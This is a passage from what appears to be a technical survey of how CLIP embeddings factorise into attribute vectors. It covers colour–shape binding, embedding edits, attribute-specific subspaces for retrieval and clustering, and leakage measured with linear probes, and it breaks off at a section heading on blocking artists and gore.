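| MPI3D | Real objects of varying colour, shape, size and position | 7 | 64,800 |
| PUG-Animal | Rendered animals of varying size and texture in 64 settings | 4 | 39,168 |

For dSprites, a sum built from only 49 factor vectors has to predict all 180,000 embeddings.

The group first trained a linear probe for each factor and kept only the directions that the probes used. This discards anything in the embedding unrelated to the listed factors. After whitening, R² was about 0.4 to 0.6 for the trained models and 0.12 to 0.42, depending on the image set, for a CLIP-type encoder with random weights. Every trained model scored higher than the random-weight encoder on each set.

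The score covers only the directions that the probes span (at most 49 of several hundred on dSprites), so these figures do not mean that sums explain half of a CLIP embedding. A whitened score of 0.5 could also mean that sums explain half of the variation in every direction, or all of it in half of the directions and none in the rest. A clean colour part and a badly mixed shape part could therefore produce the same score as two moderately mixed parts.

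The unexplained variation was spread over many directions, with none dominating. This rules out a simple missing factor, such as one extra direction for brightness. It doesn't show that the variation has no structure, which is how Uselis and colleagues interpret it. If every combination of colour and shape had its own small vector, the unexplained variation would also be spread out, but it would contain useful information about which combination the picture shows.

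An untrained network may score high because two pictures of the same cube in different places share most of their pixels, and even random weights preserve some of that similarity. The effect of training is therefore the difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores, rather than the trained network's whole score.

Accurate probes would not have settled the matter either, because a linear classifier only needs each point to be on the correct side of a boundary, and points can move a lot without crossing one. Uselis and colleagues constructed sets of points that linear classifiers sort perfectly but whose R² is as low as 0.32.

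The survey's results on angles are stronger. For every pair of factors, the group compared the directions of their values and averaged the absolute cosines. The average was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models, compared with 0.32 in the untrained encoder. Removing one direction removes 1% of the other's squared length at a cosine of 0.1, and about 10% at 0.32. A few pairs may overlap more than the average, and removing a subspace of many directions removes more of the other factor than removing a single direction does. Still, for factors like these, leakage caused by directions that aren't perpendicular should usually be small.

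Directions within a factor were much more alike, with an average similarity of about 0.54. On dSprites, for example, the six size vectors lie almost along a line, and one dimension captured at least 95% of their variation. The ten vertical positions in MPI3D took four dimensions, and unordered factors such as the kind of animal took more. These subspaces are still tiny compared with the noun and adjective subspaces, which have several hundred dimensions, probably because a factor like size is a single property, while nouns cover thousands.

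### Factorisation and unfamiliar combinations

If the theory is broadly right, encoders that factorise better should also generalise better to combinations not seen in training. Uselis and colleagues trained one classifier per factor on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Across models, higher R² correlated with higher accuracy on all three image sets. The pattern held when they varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened where accuracy was close to perfect.

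This correlation is across models that differ in size, training data and much else, so a better encoder might improve both numbers without one causing the other. Both numbers also depend on the same probes, but the group found the same trend when it replaced the trained probes with CLIP's own text embeddings.

The text embeddings also allowed tests on less artificial pictures. ImageNet-AO contains images described by an adjective and a noun, and many of the pairs are unusual. The group used 3,243 images covering 80 adjectives and 80 nouns. Many pairs were missing, so the group solved for the vectors by least squares. Models with higher R² were again more accurate. In one CLIP model, the average cosine between noun and adjective directions was 0.07, against about 0.49 in an untrained encoder. R² was less closely related to accuracy for single images. Some images with a high R² were misclassified,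 and some with an R² below 0.1 were classified correctly.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that CLIP also does well on unfamiliar combinations of objects in ordinary photographs. Its retrieval was almost as good for objects that never occurred together in the training data as for objects that did, and the average frequency of the individual objects in that data predicted its performance. The paper concludes that CLIP learns each object class independently. This is good evidence for separate object vectors outside rendered scenes, but the retrieval task does not test whether CLIP can tell which attribute belongs to which object, such as whether the dog or the piano in a picture is black.

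### Two objects in one picture

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, studied scenes that each contain two objects varying in colour and kind. One set, PUG:SPARE, shows animals of 8 species in 12 colours, and another, CLEVR, shows 3 simple solids in 8 colours. "Object" here means a combination of colour and kind, such as a red cube, not just a shape.

The group first tested whether the embedding of a scene is the sum of two object vectors. They estimated the vector for "red cube" by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain one. For CLIP's image encoder, the sums explained 75% of the variation on PUG:SPARE, or 84% with separate vectors for different positions in the scene. For captions, the figures were 90% and 92%.

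An untrained image encoder scored 47% and 53%, while random vectors scored 1%. Most of the untrained encoder's score must therefore come from similarities between the pictures. In a harder test, the real embedding nearest to the sum had to be that of the right scene. This happened 93% of the time for CLIP and 25% for the untrained encoder. Probe accuracy differed much less, at 98% for sums from CLIP and 90% for sums from the untrained encoder.

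CLIP also represents objects partly as sums of their attributes. If each colour and each species has its own vector, four vectors describe a scene with two objects. These explained 71% of the variation in CLIP's image embeddings when the vectors could differ by position, but only 30% when "red" had to have the same vector everywhere. A single vector for each colour, regardless of position, therefore describes CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes rather poorly.

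The numerical example shows why the last few per cent can matter. Adding the embeddings of a red cube and a blue sphere gives (3, 2) + (−3, 0) = (0, 2). Swapping the colours gives (3, −2) + (−3, 0) = (0, −2). The colour and shape vectors add up to (0, 0) in both cases, so the two scenes differ only in the remainder that those vectors don't predict. This remainder is +1 on the second axis for a red cube or blue sphere and −1 for a red sphere or blue cube. An R² for factorisation counts it as error, even though nothing else in the summed embeddings shows which colour goes with which shape.

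### Replacing one object

If a scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' vectors, subtracting the vector for "red cube" and adding the one for "green cube" should give the embedding of the same scene with a green cube. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh made such edits to CLIP embeddings of CLEVR scenes and checked which real scene was nearest to the result. The nearest was the intended scene in essentially every case. The edits still succeeded 97% of the time when the object vectors came from images containing a single object.

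Those results cover only scenes in which the two objects have nothing in common. If the objects share a colour or a shape, success on CLEVR drops to 38%, or 8% with vectors from single-object pictures. With a larger CLIP model, success drops from 98% to 10%. PUG:SPARE has no results for this harder case. It has 7,392 scenes, which matches the number of ways to choose two animals with different colours and different species (12 × 11 × 8 × 7).

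The group suspects that shared properties overlap in the embedding. A scene with two red objects may not be encoded as twice as red as a scene with one, so subtracting a whole red object would also remove redness that should remain for the other. Weaker edits often worked better in these cases, which fits this explanation. A user would therefore have to know what else is in the picture before choosing how strongly to edit.

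The embedding arithmetic also worked on more realistic pictures, though less well. The group used an image generator to make 625 scenes, each with two everyday items, such as a striped mug beside a floral chair. The edited embedding was nearest to the intended scene in 68% of cases, compared with 0.16% by chance.

All of these experiments edit an embedding and compare the result with other embeddings. They show that the edited embedding is usually close to the intended one, but not that an image generator would produce the intended picture from it.

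### Removing colours, kinds and whole objects

The group next subtracted vectors from each scene's embedding and trained new probes on what was left. One set of probes predicted the colours and kinds present, and another predicted the whole objects. A scene counted as correct only if everything present scored higher than everything absent.

| What was subtracted | CLIP: colours and kinds | CLIP: whole objects | Untrained: colours and kinds | Untrained: whole objects |
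|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Colour and kind vectors | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Whole-object vectors | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Colour and kind vectors, shuffled | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

*Probe accuracy on image embeddings, from Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh. Shuffled vectors belong to randomly reassigned colours and kinds.*

After the colour and kind vectors were subtracted, the probes could barely classify colours and kinds but could still identify most whole objects. Results on PUG:SPARE show the same pattern, with a somewhat larger loss for whole objects, from 0.88 to 0.73.

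Once the colour and shape vectors are subtracted, a probe can detect "red cube" but not "red", even though every red cube is red. This is possible because the probes are linear. In the numerical example, the subtraction leaves +1 for the red cube and the blue sphere and −1 for the red sphere and the blue cube. Each colour has one object on either side, so no threshold separates red from blue. With more dimensions, each object can have a remainder in its own direction, which lets a probe pick out "red cube" while "red" as a class has no direction of its own.

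A colour score near zero therefore means only that a linear probe for colour can't find the colour information, which may still be present. The same limit applies to every split that researchers check for leakage with linear probes. A part of the embedding could pass a test for colour and still let someone work out the colour from the object's identity.

The table also shows that much of the result follows from the method. Subtracting the average for each colour leaves red scenes and other scenes with nearly the same average embedding, so a linear probe can barely separate them. This would happen with nearly any encoder, and the untrained one shows the same drop, from 0.76 to 0.06. The whole-object columns give a more informative comparison, since CLIP starts higher there and stays higher. Training seems to have made objects easier to identify, but the removal test can't show that training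 created the two-level arrangement.

### Why CLIP's pairings do not carry over to new objects

Separate probes can recover colour–shape pairings from CLIP's image and text embeddings, but CLIP often fails to use these pairings when it matches images with captions. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh suggest that the two encoders store the pairings in ways that follow no common rule.

To look for a rule, they trained small neural networks to predict a scene's CLIP embedding from a list of its colours and shapes. They then tested the networks on scenes made only of combinations absent from training. If there were no purple cylinders in the training scenes, for instance, a network had to predict the embedding from what it had learned about other purple things and other cylinders. The predicted embeddings usually had the right colours and shapes, with a best accuracy of 97% for images. But the best accuracy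 for whole objects was 17% for images and 21% for captions. Two methods based on decision trees did no better. CLIP appears to store something like a separate entry for each combination, which helps only with the combinations it has stored.

The test may underestimate CLIP, though. CLEVR has only 24 possible objects and PUG:SPARE has 96, so the networks had few examples from which to learn a rule. With so few, a rule too complicated to learn would give the same result as no rule at all.

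The group then trained models from scratch to see whether one vector per scene can support a general rule at all. These models have CLIP's two-encoder design but receive lists of property codes instead of images and sentences. The test scenes contained only objects absent from training, and the wrong answer choices included objects with swapped properties. With 400 possible objects, the models had to see about half of them before they reliably identified new ones. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect when the share rose from 30% to 40%. Experiments with simple pictures, some noisy and overlapping, gave similar results.

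These models recognise both properties and their pairings with one vector per scene. This is direct evidence against a general conflict between the two, which Kang and colleagues claimed to have proved for any space that uses cosine similarity.

The rule in the successful models seems to involve multiplication. A purely additive formula predicted the colours and shapes of new objects but not their pairings. Adding a term in which the vectors for different properties are multiplied, coordinate by coordinate, made the pairings predictable too. Let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and s be +1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere. The four embeddings in the numerical example are then

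z = (3c, s + cs)

The product cs, where c stands for colour and s for shape, is +1 for a red cube or a blue sphere and −1 for a red sphere or a blue cube, so it shows how colour and shape are paired. With 12 colours and 8 species, 20 multipliers, one for each colour and each species, can generate a distinct term for each of the 96 animals, including ones the model has never seen. Across about 500 models, those that generalised better also fitted a product formula better. The same formula failed on CLIP, where accuracy for new whole objects stayed near zero.

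If a model is split into an "object" part and a "colour" part, neither part records which object has which colour, because both stay the same when two objects swap colours. Replacing red with green in the colour part would change the colour, but the rest of the embedding would still be that of a red cube. To recolour the cube completely, a user needs a vector for the whole object, and CLIP seems to need a different one for each combination. A model with a product rule makes those vectors predictable, but the effect of a colour then depends on the shape, so the model still has no single part that fully controls colour.

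### The same edit in different scenes

Grids average over every context, which can hide how much a factor's effect varies from one picture to another. In *StyleComposer*, Lee and colleagues applied the same colour and texture edits to five generated scenes and found that the average directions of change agreed only weakly, with mean cosines of 0.24 and 0.37.

The cosine varied widely between pairs of scenes, from 0.03 to 0.46 for colour and from 0.20 to 0.58 for texture. In some pairs, the colour changes had almost nothing in common. No single scene was responsible, since the mean stayed between 0.18 and 0.31 for colour and between 0.29 and 0.44 for texture whichever scene was left out. In Lee and colleagues' plot, the changes grouped by scene rather than by type of edit.

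The colour figure, however, averages changes that have no overall direction. The edits rotated the hue through nearly a full circle, and the embeddings moved along curves that looped back towards their starting points. The average change therefore points from the original picture's embedding towards the middle of its loop. This is another reason, besides the scenes' different palettes, to give more weight to the texture result.

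This result conflicts with the survey less than it appears to, because the two measured different things. The survey measured how well shared vectors predict embeddings in directions chosen because they carry the factors. Lee and colleagues used all 512 dimensions, so their measure also includes the side effects of an edit. Both found a shared component and a large remainder.

CLIP's space may be poorly suited to finding a fixed colour direction. Lee and colleagues had more success with the compressed code that the image generator Flux uses internally, which has 16 numbers for each position in a picture. They computed three directions from 512 plain-coloured images. When they edited the colours of the five scenes, these directions captured 93% of the change, compared with the 19% expected if it were spread evenly across all 16 dimensions. But the directions are not exclusive to colour, since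 they also captured 56% of the change from texture edits and 39% of the change from rearranging the picture, even with the palette matched to the original.

### Backgrounds, greys and written colour names

A factor vector may be readable without influencing how CLIP labels a picture. To test the labels, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, made 440,000 pictures of a plain shape on a plain background, covering 8 shapes and 11 basic colours. They compared each picture with captions that named different colours.

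When neither the shape nor the background was black, white or grey, a bare colour name matched the background in 79% of cases. With captions of the form "The color of the object is …", the best match was the shape's colour in 83% of cases. With "background" in place of "object", the best match was the background's colour in 81% of cases.

This is a small success at binding. If caption embeddings were exact sums of a vector for the colour and a vector for the rest of the sentence, changing "object" to "background" would add the same amount to every colour's score, and the highest-scoring colour would stay the same. CLIP's answers do switch, so the switch must depend on the embeddings not factorising exactly. This need not involve much understanding of objects, because CLIP could produce the same switch by linking "background" to the colour that covers the larger area.

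Results were very different for black, white and grey shapes. With a grey shape on a red background, the best-matching caption about the object's colour was almost always "red". Across all pictures of a black, white or grey shape on a coloured background, CLIP gave the shape's real colour in 0.15% of cases. When the background was also black, white or grey, it was right 74% of the time. The embedding evidently contains information about these colours, but a brighter colour nearby overrides it when the image is compared with captions. A probe trained on a complete grid could identify "grey" well without revealing this problem.

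Arias and colleagues also gave CLIP a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word for a different colour. On white backgrounds, CLIP chose the ink colour in 16.7% of cases and the written colour in 81.1%. On coloured backgrounds, it chose the ink colour in 2.4%, the written colour in 59.5% and the background colour in 38.0%. Captions about the background gave almost the same percentages, so the wording that had worked for plain shapes no longer worked when the picture contained a colour name.

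Arias and colleagues found some neurons in the image encoder that respond to a particular colour whether it appears as ink, as background or as a written word. A direction for "red" computed from plain shapes might also respond to all three. None of the image sets in the survey varies written words as a factor, so a vector could seem to encode only colour on all of them and still respond to the word "red" printed in black.

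## Retrieval and clustering by one chosen attribute

Someone with a large photo collection may want pictures that match a given one in colour, action or mood, whatever else they show. Such searches are a practical way to test how well the embedding space has been split into subspaces for different attributes. Researchers transform the embeddings to bring out one attribute, then check whether images with the same value of that attribute end up close together.

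The researchers measure this in two ways. For retrieval, they rank the collection by similarity to a query image and compute the mean average precision. At each correct image in the ranking, they take the share of images so far that are correct, then average these shares. If the correct images are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the query scores 0.92. For clustering, they use the k-means algorithm to sort the embeddings into groups without using labels. They then pair groups with labels to get the most matches, and calculate the share of images that match.

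Raw CLIP does well only if the chosen attribute already dominates its embeddings. Clevr-4 is a set of about 10,000 rendered images whose objects vary in shape, colour, texture and number, with ten values for each. On this set, Fioresi and colleagues measured a retrieval score for CLIP of 79.5% for shape, but 23.0% for colour, 19.0% for texture and 13.9% for count. A random ranking would score about 10%.

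### The span of an attribute's labels

The simplest way to split the embedding is to project it onto the span of an attribute's label embeddings, which Fioresi and colleagues use as a baseline. With ten colour names, this span has at most ten of the embedding's 768 dimensions, so it is far narrower than the noun subspace used for classification, which kept 500 of 512.

The factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹, which corrects for overlap between the labels, has a large effect. Suppose two labels have a cosine of 0.8. Without the correction, the formula multiplies the part of an image embedding along the labels' shared direction by 1.8, but multiplies the part along the direction that distinguishes them by only 0.2. When Fioresi and colleagues transformed only the query, the average retrieval score on Clevr-4 was 15.9% without the correction and 43.8% with it.

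Also projecting the stored images raised the score to 55.6%. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so (Pq)·(Px) = (Pq)·x for any query q and stored image x. The gain must therefore come from rescaling the projected images to length 1, which removes differences in how much of each image lies in the span.

Class names give useful directions. *DEFTS* compared the span of the class names with a subspace of the same dimension, made of the directions in which the images vary most. Classification by class averages was consistently more accurate in the span of the class names, and this did not seem to depend on the quality of the prompt template around them.

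### Differences between prompts

Yun, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection*, build a subspace from the differences between prompts. Their method, LAFT, embeds prompts such as "a photo of a person with brown hair" and "an image of a blond child", takes the difference between every two embeddings, and uses PCA to find the main directions of these differences. Subtraction cancels whatever the prompts have in common, including the offset that separates text from images. For n prompts t₁, …, tₙ with mean t̄,

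Σᵢ<ⱼ (tᵢ − tⱼ)(tᵢ − tⱼ)ᵀ = n Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)(tᵢ − t̄)ᵀ

The differences are therefore largest in the directions where the prompts vary most around their mean. In effect, LAFT uses the label span with the mean removed and the weakest directions dropped.

A user can keep these directions to focus on an attribute or delete them to ignore it. Yun and colleagues tested both on anomaly detection, in which a program is given only normal images as examples and must then spot unusual ones. It scores each new image by its similarity to the 30 nearest normal images. The results below give the chance that the program rates a random anomalous image as more unusual than a random normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

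With coloured handwritten digits, the separation was almost perfect. The normal images were red digits from 0 to 4. In the number subspace, the program scored 98.5% at detecting unusual numbers and 52.7% at detecting unusual colours. In the colour subspace, it scored 100% for colours and 51.2% for numbers.

The separation was less complete on Waterbirds, a set of images of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds. Keeping the bird subspace raised the score for birds from 82.3% to 95.3%, but the score for backgrounds also rose, from 68.0% to 70.6%, when it should have dropped to 50%. Bird type and background are independent in the test images, so the bird subspace must contain information about the background. The bird names are a likely source, since the difference between the embeddings of "gull" and "woodpecker" may partly reflect habitat.

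Deleting the background subspace worked better, lowering the background score to 52.7%, but it took 192 directions. Yun and colleagues typically keep 8 to 32 when they focus on an attribute. A low score after a deletion also doesn't prove that the information is gone. In a test on celebrity portraits, deleting gender directions cut one detector's score for gender from 96.9% to 32.4%. Reversing that detector's ranking would give 67.6%, so some information about gender remained.

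### Overlap between the subspaces

The leak in the bird subspace may be typical. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning*, measured the overlap between label subspaces for different attributes and found that every pair overlapped more than randomly oriented subspaces of the same size would. Part of this overlap probably comes from how they build the subspaces. Their formula doesn't subtract the mean, so each subspace contains much of the direction that all text embeddings share.

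The overlap affected image search. When Wang and colleagues searched for images with the same colour as a picture of gears, raw CLIP returned only gears, mostly in other colours. After projection onto the colour subspace, several results were still gears in the wrong colour. The weaker directions in that subspace distinguished colours less well and shapes better than the strongest ones, so Wang and colleagues dropped them. Before projecting, they also removed other attributes' subspaces from the image embeddings, choosing those that held much of the embeddings but little of the target subspace. This improved clustering scores by 22.21% on average over an earlier projection method.

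*CLAY* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the shared text direction by working in the tangent space, as Oldfield and colleagues did. It also rotates the image embeddings so that their mean coincides with the text mean. Using the tangent space alone barely changed retrieval or made it worse. Combining it with the rotation improved retrieval by 0.8 to 2.2 points over a flat projection without rotation.

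The method raised CLIP's colour retrieval on Clevr-4 from 19.9% to 67.9%, using 50 directions computed from prompts that ChatGPT wrote. Texture retrieval rose only from 18.1% to 22.2%, and count retrieval from 13.9% to 21.8%. Either the image embeddings contain little information about texture and count, or that information lies in directions that the prompts don't capture.

*Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models* (2025) argues that simple PCA can't easily decompose CLIP embeddings because CLIP doesn't guarantee a disentangled representation. It instead uses a large vision-language model to find a complex non-linear mapping. For texture, though, a linear method is enough if it learns from labelled images.

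### Turning an attribute's name into a transformation

Fioresi and colleagues train a network that takes CLIP's text embedding of an attribute's name, such as "color" or "camera angle", and produces a matrix W and a vector b. Each image embedding v then becomes

v′ = vWᵀ + b

This is an affine map, a linear transformation followed by a shift. Unlike a projection, which can only keep or drop directions, it can also stretch, shrink and mix them. The same W and b apply to every image.

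CLIP stays frozen, and training changes only the small three-layer network that produces the map. Each training batch uses one attribute. A red cube and a red sphere count as a match if the attribute is colour, but not if it is shape. If P(i) is the set of images in the batch that match image i, the main loss is

−(1/N) Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) Σⱼ∈P(i) log [ exp(v′ᵢ·vⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(v′ᵢ·vₖ / τ) ]

This resembles CLIP's loss but compares a transformed image with untransformed ones and allows several correct answers. A second term, with a weight of 0.1, pulls each transformed image towards the text embedding of its label. Removing this term barely changed retrieval and clustering results on Clevr-4 but lowered the accuracy of matching images to label texts from 88.7% to 71.7%.

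Since the loss uses untransformed images as targets, a search service can transform the query and leave its stored embeddings as they are. For clustering, Fioresi and colleagues apply the map to all the images. When they learned only the shift b, clustering accuracy on Clevr-4 stayed at 32.2%, while the full map reached 75.4% in the same experiment. Adding a fixed vector moves all the embeddings together, so it barely changes which ones are close to each other.

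The main tests used Clevr-4 and two other image sets. Stanford 40 Actions contains photographs of people doing 40 different things, and some of the photographs are also labelled with a location or mood. ShotBench covers seven properties of camera work, including camera angle, lighting and how much of the scene the shot shows.

| Attribute | Raw CLIP | Label span | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clevr-4: colour | 13.1 | 80.2 | 72.1 |
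| Clevr-4: count | 13.1 | 35.6 | 59.0 |
| Clevr-4: shape | 89.2 | 97.3 | 87.6 |
| Clevr-4: texture | 13.9 | 28.0 | 73.5 |
| Stanford 40: action | 59.4 | 74.8 | 84.4 |
| Stanford 40: location | 58.6 | 59.1 | 67.3 |
| Stanford 40: mood | 75.8 | 60.8 | 88.3 |
| ShotBench: camera angle | 51.9 | 37.2 | 65.9 |
| ShotBench: lighting | 23.3 | 25.8 | 25.9 |
| ShotBench: shot size | 28.4 | 33.4 | 61.8 |

*Clustering accuracy in per cent, from Fioresi and colleagues. The table leaves out four ShotBench attributes.*

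Averaged over all the attributes in each set, the learned map reached 73.0% on Clevr-4, 80.0% on Stanford 40 and 51.6% on ShotBench. The label span reached 60.3%, 64.9% and 32.2%. For raw CLIP, the paper's main comparison gives averages of 48.8%, 65.2% and 20.8%, but its results for individual attributes average 32.3%, 64.6% and 32.5%. On ShotBench, the label span gains 11.4 points over the first set of CLIP averages but nothing over the second. The second set is easier to trust because it matches the individual results.

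When only the query was transformed, the learned map scored 77.0%, 86.3% and 41.0% in retrieval, compared with 33.8%, 43.7% and 25.2% for raw CLIP. The texture score rose from 19.0% to 75.9%. CLIP's image embeddings therefore contain texture information that a linear map can extract but that the label words mostly don't capture.

However, the comparison with the label span is uneven because the learned map was trained on labelled images, although six per class were enough for nearly the best results on Stanford 40. For colour and shape, where words already identify the right directions, the label span gave better clusters without any labelled images.

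The test images were new, but the network's training also included every attribute and value in these tests. Fioresi and colleagues trained it on 19 attributes with 187 values. The three main sets account for 14 attributes, and the other five come from playing cards, facial expressions and pictures of fruit in various artistic styles. The paper does not show that the network can respond to the name of an attribute that was not in its training, and the group leaves this to future work.

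In a smaller test of unseen values, Fioresi and colleagues left one colour out of training, then searched for images of that colour, and repeated this for all ten colours. The average retrieval score was 58.0%, compared with 22.9% for raw CLIP and 93.9% when training included every colour. Green scored 91.9%, but blue scored 33.1% and cyan 32.6%. The map evidently learned something about colour in general, but it had trouble separating a new colour from a similar one.

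The maps also helped on ordinary photographs from the standard MS-COCO collection, but much less. Colour retrieval rose from 19.7% to 24.7%, action from 21.9% to 27.4% and shot size from 30.7% to 39.3%. Another AI model generated the labels for this test, so errors in them may hide part of the improvement.

### Objects in the colour map

A transformed embedding can score highly for colour and still contain other information. Fioresi and colleagues applied the colour map to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and classified the object in each image by its five nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 97.66% before the transformation and 97.48% after.

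For example, suppose each image is represented by two numbers, the first +1 or −1 for the object and the second +1 or −1 for the colour. A map that triples the second number puts images of different colours at least 6 apart, while images of different objects in the same colour are only 2 apart. A search by colour then works perfectly, because every image of the right colour is nearer than any image of the wrong one. But the object is as easy to read as before, because the first number is unchanged.

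Fioresi and colleagues present the CIFAR-10 result as a strength, since a search for blue things that starts from a blue aeroplane will find other blue aeroplanes before blue cars. That ordering is useful for search, but as a test of separation it shows almost total leakage of class information. Zero-shot accuracy, which compares the images with class names, fell from 86.06% to 52.57%, so that measure alone would have hidden the leak.

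The group also found that the map concentrates an attribute in fewer directions. Retrieval by the attribute was much better than with raw CLIP when it used only the directions that W amplifies most, and it collapsed when it used only the remaining directions. This shows which directions encode the attribute, but not what else they encode.

### Actions and their backgrounds

Good results for actions are especially hard to interpret because people tend to do things in typical places. Fioresi and colleagues checked whether the top five search results on Stanford 40 shared the query's action, its location or both. With raw CLIP, 66.6% shared the action and 61.0% the location. With the action map, 98.1% shared the action and 58.3% still shared the location. Either a map that captured only the action or one that relied heavily on location might give this result, because people in pictures of cooking,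 for example, are often in kitchens.

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) separates the two by using videos in which a person from one clip appears against the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Given the middle frame and the names of 400 actions, CLIP matched the frame to the person's action in 4.3% of cases and to the background's action in 15.1%. For SigLIP2, a newer, similar model, the figures were 4.1% and 20.0%.

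Most answers matched neither the person's action nor the background's, which may partly reflect the unnatural images and the use of a single frame. But when Zhou and colleagues offered only five choices, including both actions, CLIP still chose the background's action more often (53.7% of cases) than the person's (29.3%).

The effect depended on how distinctive the background was. With the background of a weather forecast, CLIP predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89.1% of the time. With backgrounds from clarinet videos, it never predicted "playing clarinet", presumably because people play the clarinet in many different places.

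*DEFTS* proved that a zero-shot choice depends only on the part of the image embedding that lies in the span of the candidate labels. If CLIP's choice among action labels follows the background, as in these results, then the span of those labels must contain information about the background. This is true even of small spans, since CLIP also followed the background when choosing among five labels, which span at most five dimensions. Zhou and colleagues did not test a learned map.

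*Verbs in Action* (Momeni, Caron and colleagues, 2023) gives a plausible reason for this. The other captions in a training batch rarely describe the same scene with a different verb, so the model can usually find the right caption from the nouns and the setting.

Common benchmarks do little to expose the problem. Shvetsova and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the action in each video from a list of its objects. The test videos that all nine versions got right made up 73% of UCF101 and 55% of Kinetics-400, but only 7% of Something-Something v2. A subspace labeled "action" could therefore do well on the first two datasets even if it held only objects.

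Scenery can also help identify an action, so a subspace that responds to ice may be good enough for someone searching for pictures of skating. Zhou and colleagues trained an ordinary video classifier on people cut out from their backgrounds. It predicted the background's action in 2.1% of the mixed videos, down from 23.4%, but its accuracy on normal videos also fell, from 49.9% to 23.5%.

Lim and colleagues provide the best evidence that an action subspace can hold more than scenery. They generated 6,745 pictures of people that combine different actions, backgrounds and ages. Projecting images onto their action subspace raised CLIP's retrieval by action from 54.4% to 81.3%, and using the background subspace raised retrieval by background from 41.8% to 82.4%. Since each action appears with many backgrounds, the background alone can't explain the improvement in retrieval by action. But the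 generator may have added objects that reveal the action, such as a racket for tennis. Lim and colleagues also don't report how well the action subspace retrieves backgrounds, which would directly measure how much background information leaks into it. The action branch that Zhang and colleagues trained on robot videos needs a similar check, because a kitchen task can also reveal the action.

### Similarities to random strings

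High accuracy in a space where every axis has a name is weak evidence that the names explain anything. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) replaced each image embedding with a list of its similarities to many short texts, such as "red" or "heart-shaped". They then trained linear probes to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet from these lists. A probe on the raw CLIP embedding reached 73.1% accuracy. Probes on the lists reached 71.1% with a large pool of meaningful attributes, and still reached 65.4% when random strings replaced the attributes.

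Linear algebra explains most of this. If the rows of a matrix T are the text embeddings, the similarities are s = Tv, apart from a constant scale. A probe that gives the similarities the weights u computes

u·s = u·(Tv) = (Tᵀu)·v

This is a linear probe on the original embedding. The CLIP embeddings in this experiment have 1,024 dimensions, so similarities to 1,024 texts with linearly independent embeddings would preserve the whole image embedding, whatever the texts meant. Any probe on the embedding would then have an exact equivalent on the similarities.

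The meaning of the attributes can account for at most the 5.7-point gap between attributes and random strings. Gare and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the vocabulary matters, but some of it may only reflect how easily a probe trains on each set of similarities, since the embeddings of random strings could be harder to tell apart. The attribute scores also overlap more than CLIP's own coordinates do. An image that scores high for "ripe" tends to score high for "red" as well, so a user can't treat each score as separate evidence.

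A second control removes the class name from the text. Some classifiers use a language model to describe each class, then match images to phrases such as "a strawberry, which is red". Gare and colleagues found that such descriptions gave 59.5% accuracy on ImageNet with the class names and 15.5% without them. The accuracy therefore depends mostly on the names, even though the descriptions seem to explain the decision. Choosing the five attributes per class that best fit the training images raised the accuracy without names to 23.8%.

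A user searching for pictures with the same camera angle can judge the results by looking at them, without knowing why the method works. But a named map isn't enough to understand the model. For the larger CLIP model, each map that Fioresi and colleagues' network produces has 590,592 numbers, and only the network's input has a readable label. They note that the label is a convenience, since the network doesn't fundamentally need text to specify an attribute.

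The maps also change how images are compared, so they don't explain CLIP's original similarities. Those similarities ranked images by texture only a little better than chance, but after the transformation, images are easy to retrieve by texture. A learned map can therefore reveal information that CLIP's embeddings contain but that hardly affects how CLIP compares images.

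## Image generation and concept removal as tests of control

Some image generators take a CLIP embedding as input and produce a matching picture. A researcher can embed a prompt, delete a subspace from the embedding and see what the generator produces from the rest. If the noun subspace holds the object, deleting that subspace from the embedding of "a penguin in the snow" should produce a picture of snow without a penguin.

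The pictures need careful interpretation because a generator fills in whatever the embedding leaves open. If a projection deleted all information about colour, the picture would still have colours, probably ones that were common in the generator's training data. Generating many pictures from the same embedding with different random noise helps to some extent, because properties that the embedding specifies should stay the same while others vary. But a property may also stay the same because the generator has a strong default. A generator may also ignore information that the embedding still contains, which could make it look as if the projection had removed that information.

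### Removing the noun or adjective part

Oldfield and colleagues deleted a subspace from each prompt's text embedding before passing it to Paella, an image generator that works from 1,024-dimensional CLIP embeddings. For prompts naming artists, deleting 32 noun directions left artworks in the artist's style, while deleting 768 adjective directions left pictures of the artist as a person. For descriptive prompts, deleting 768 noun directions left textures, such as snow or a multicoloured pattern, while deleting 768 adjective directions left a plain penguin or an ordinary view of New York City.

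Deleting 768 directions leaves only the 256 that rank lowest for adjectives, and these can be enough to produce a recognisable penguin. However, such a large deletion also moves the embedding towards the average of all embeddings, which might by itself make a picture plainer. Deleting 768 random directions would show how much of the effect comes from this movement, but the paper includes no such pictures. It does report that noun and adjective deletions of the same size have opposite effects, so this movement can't be the whole explanation.

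The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often each deletion worked. Materzyńska and colleagues got a more informative result from their spelling projections by running text-recognition software on thousands of generated pictures.

### Blocking artists and gore

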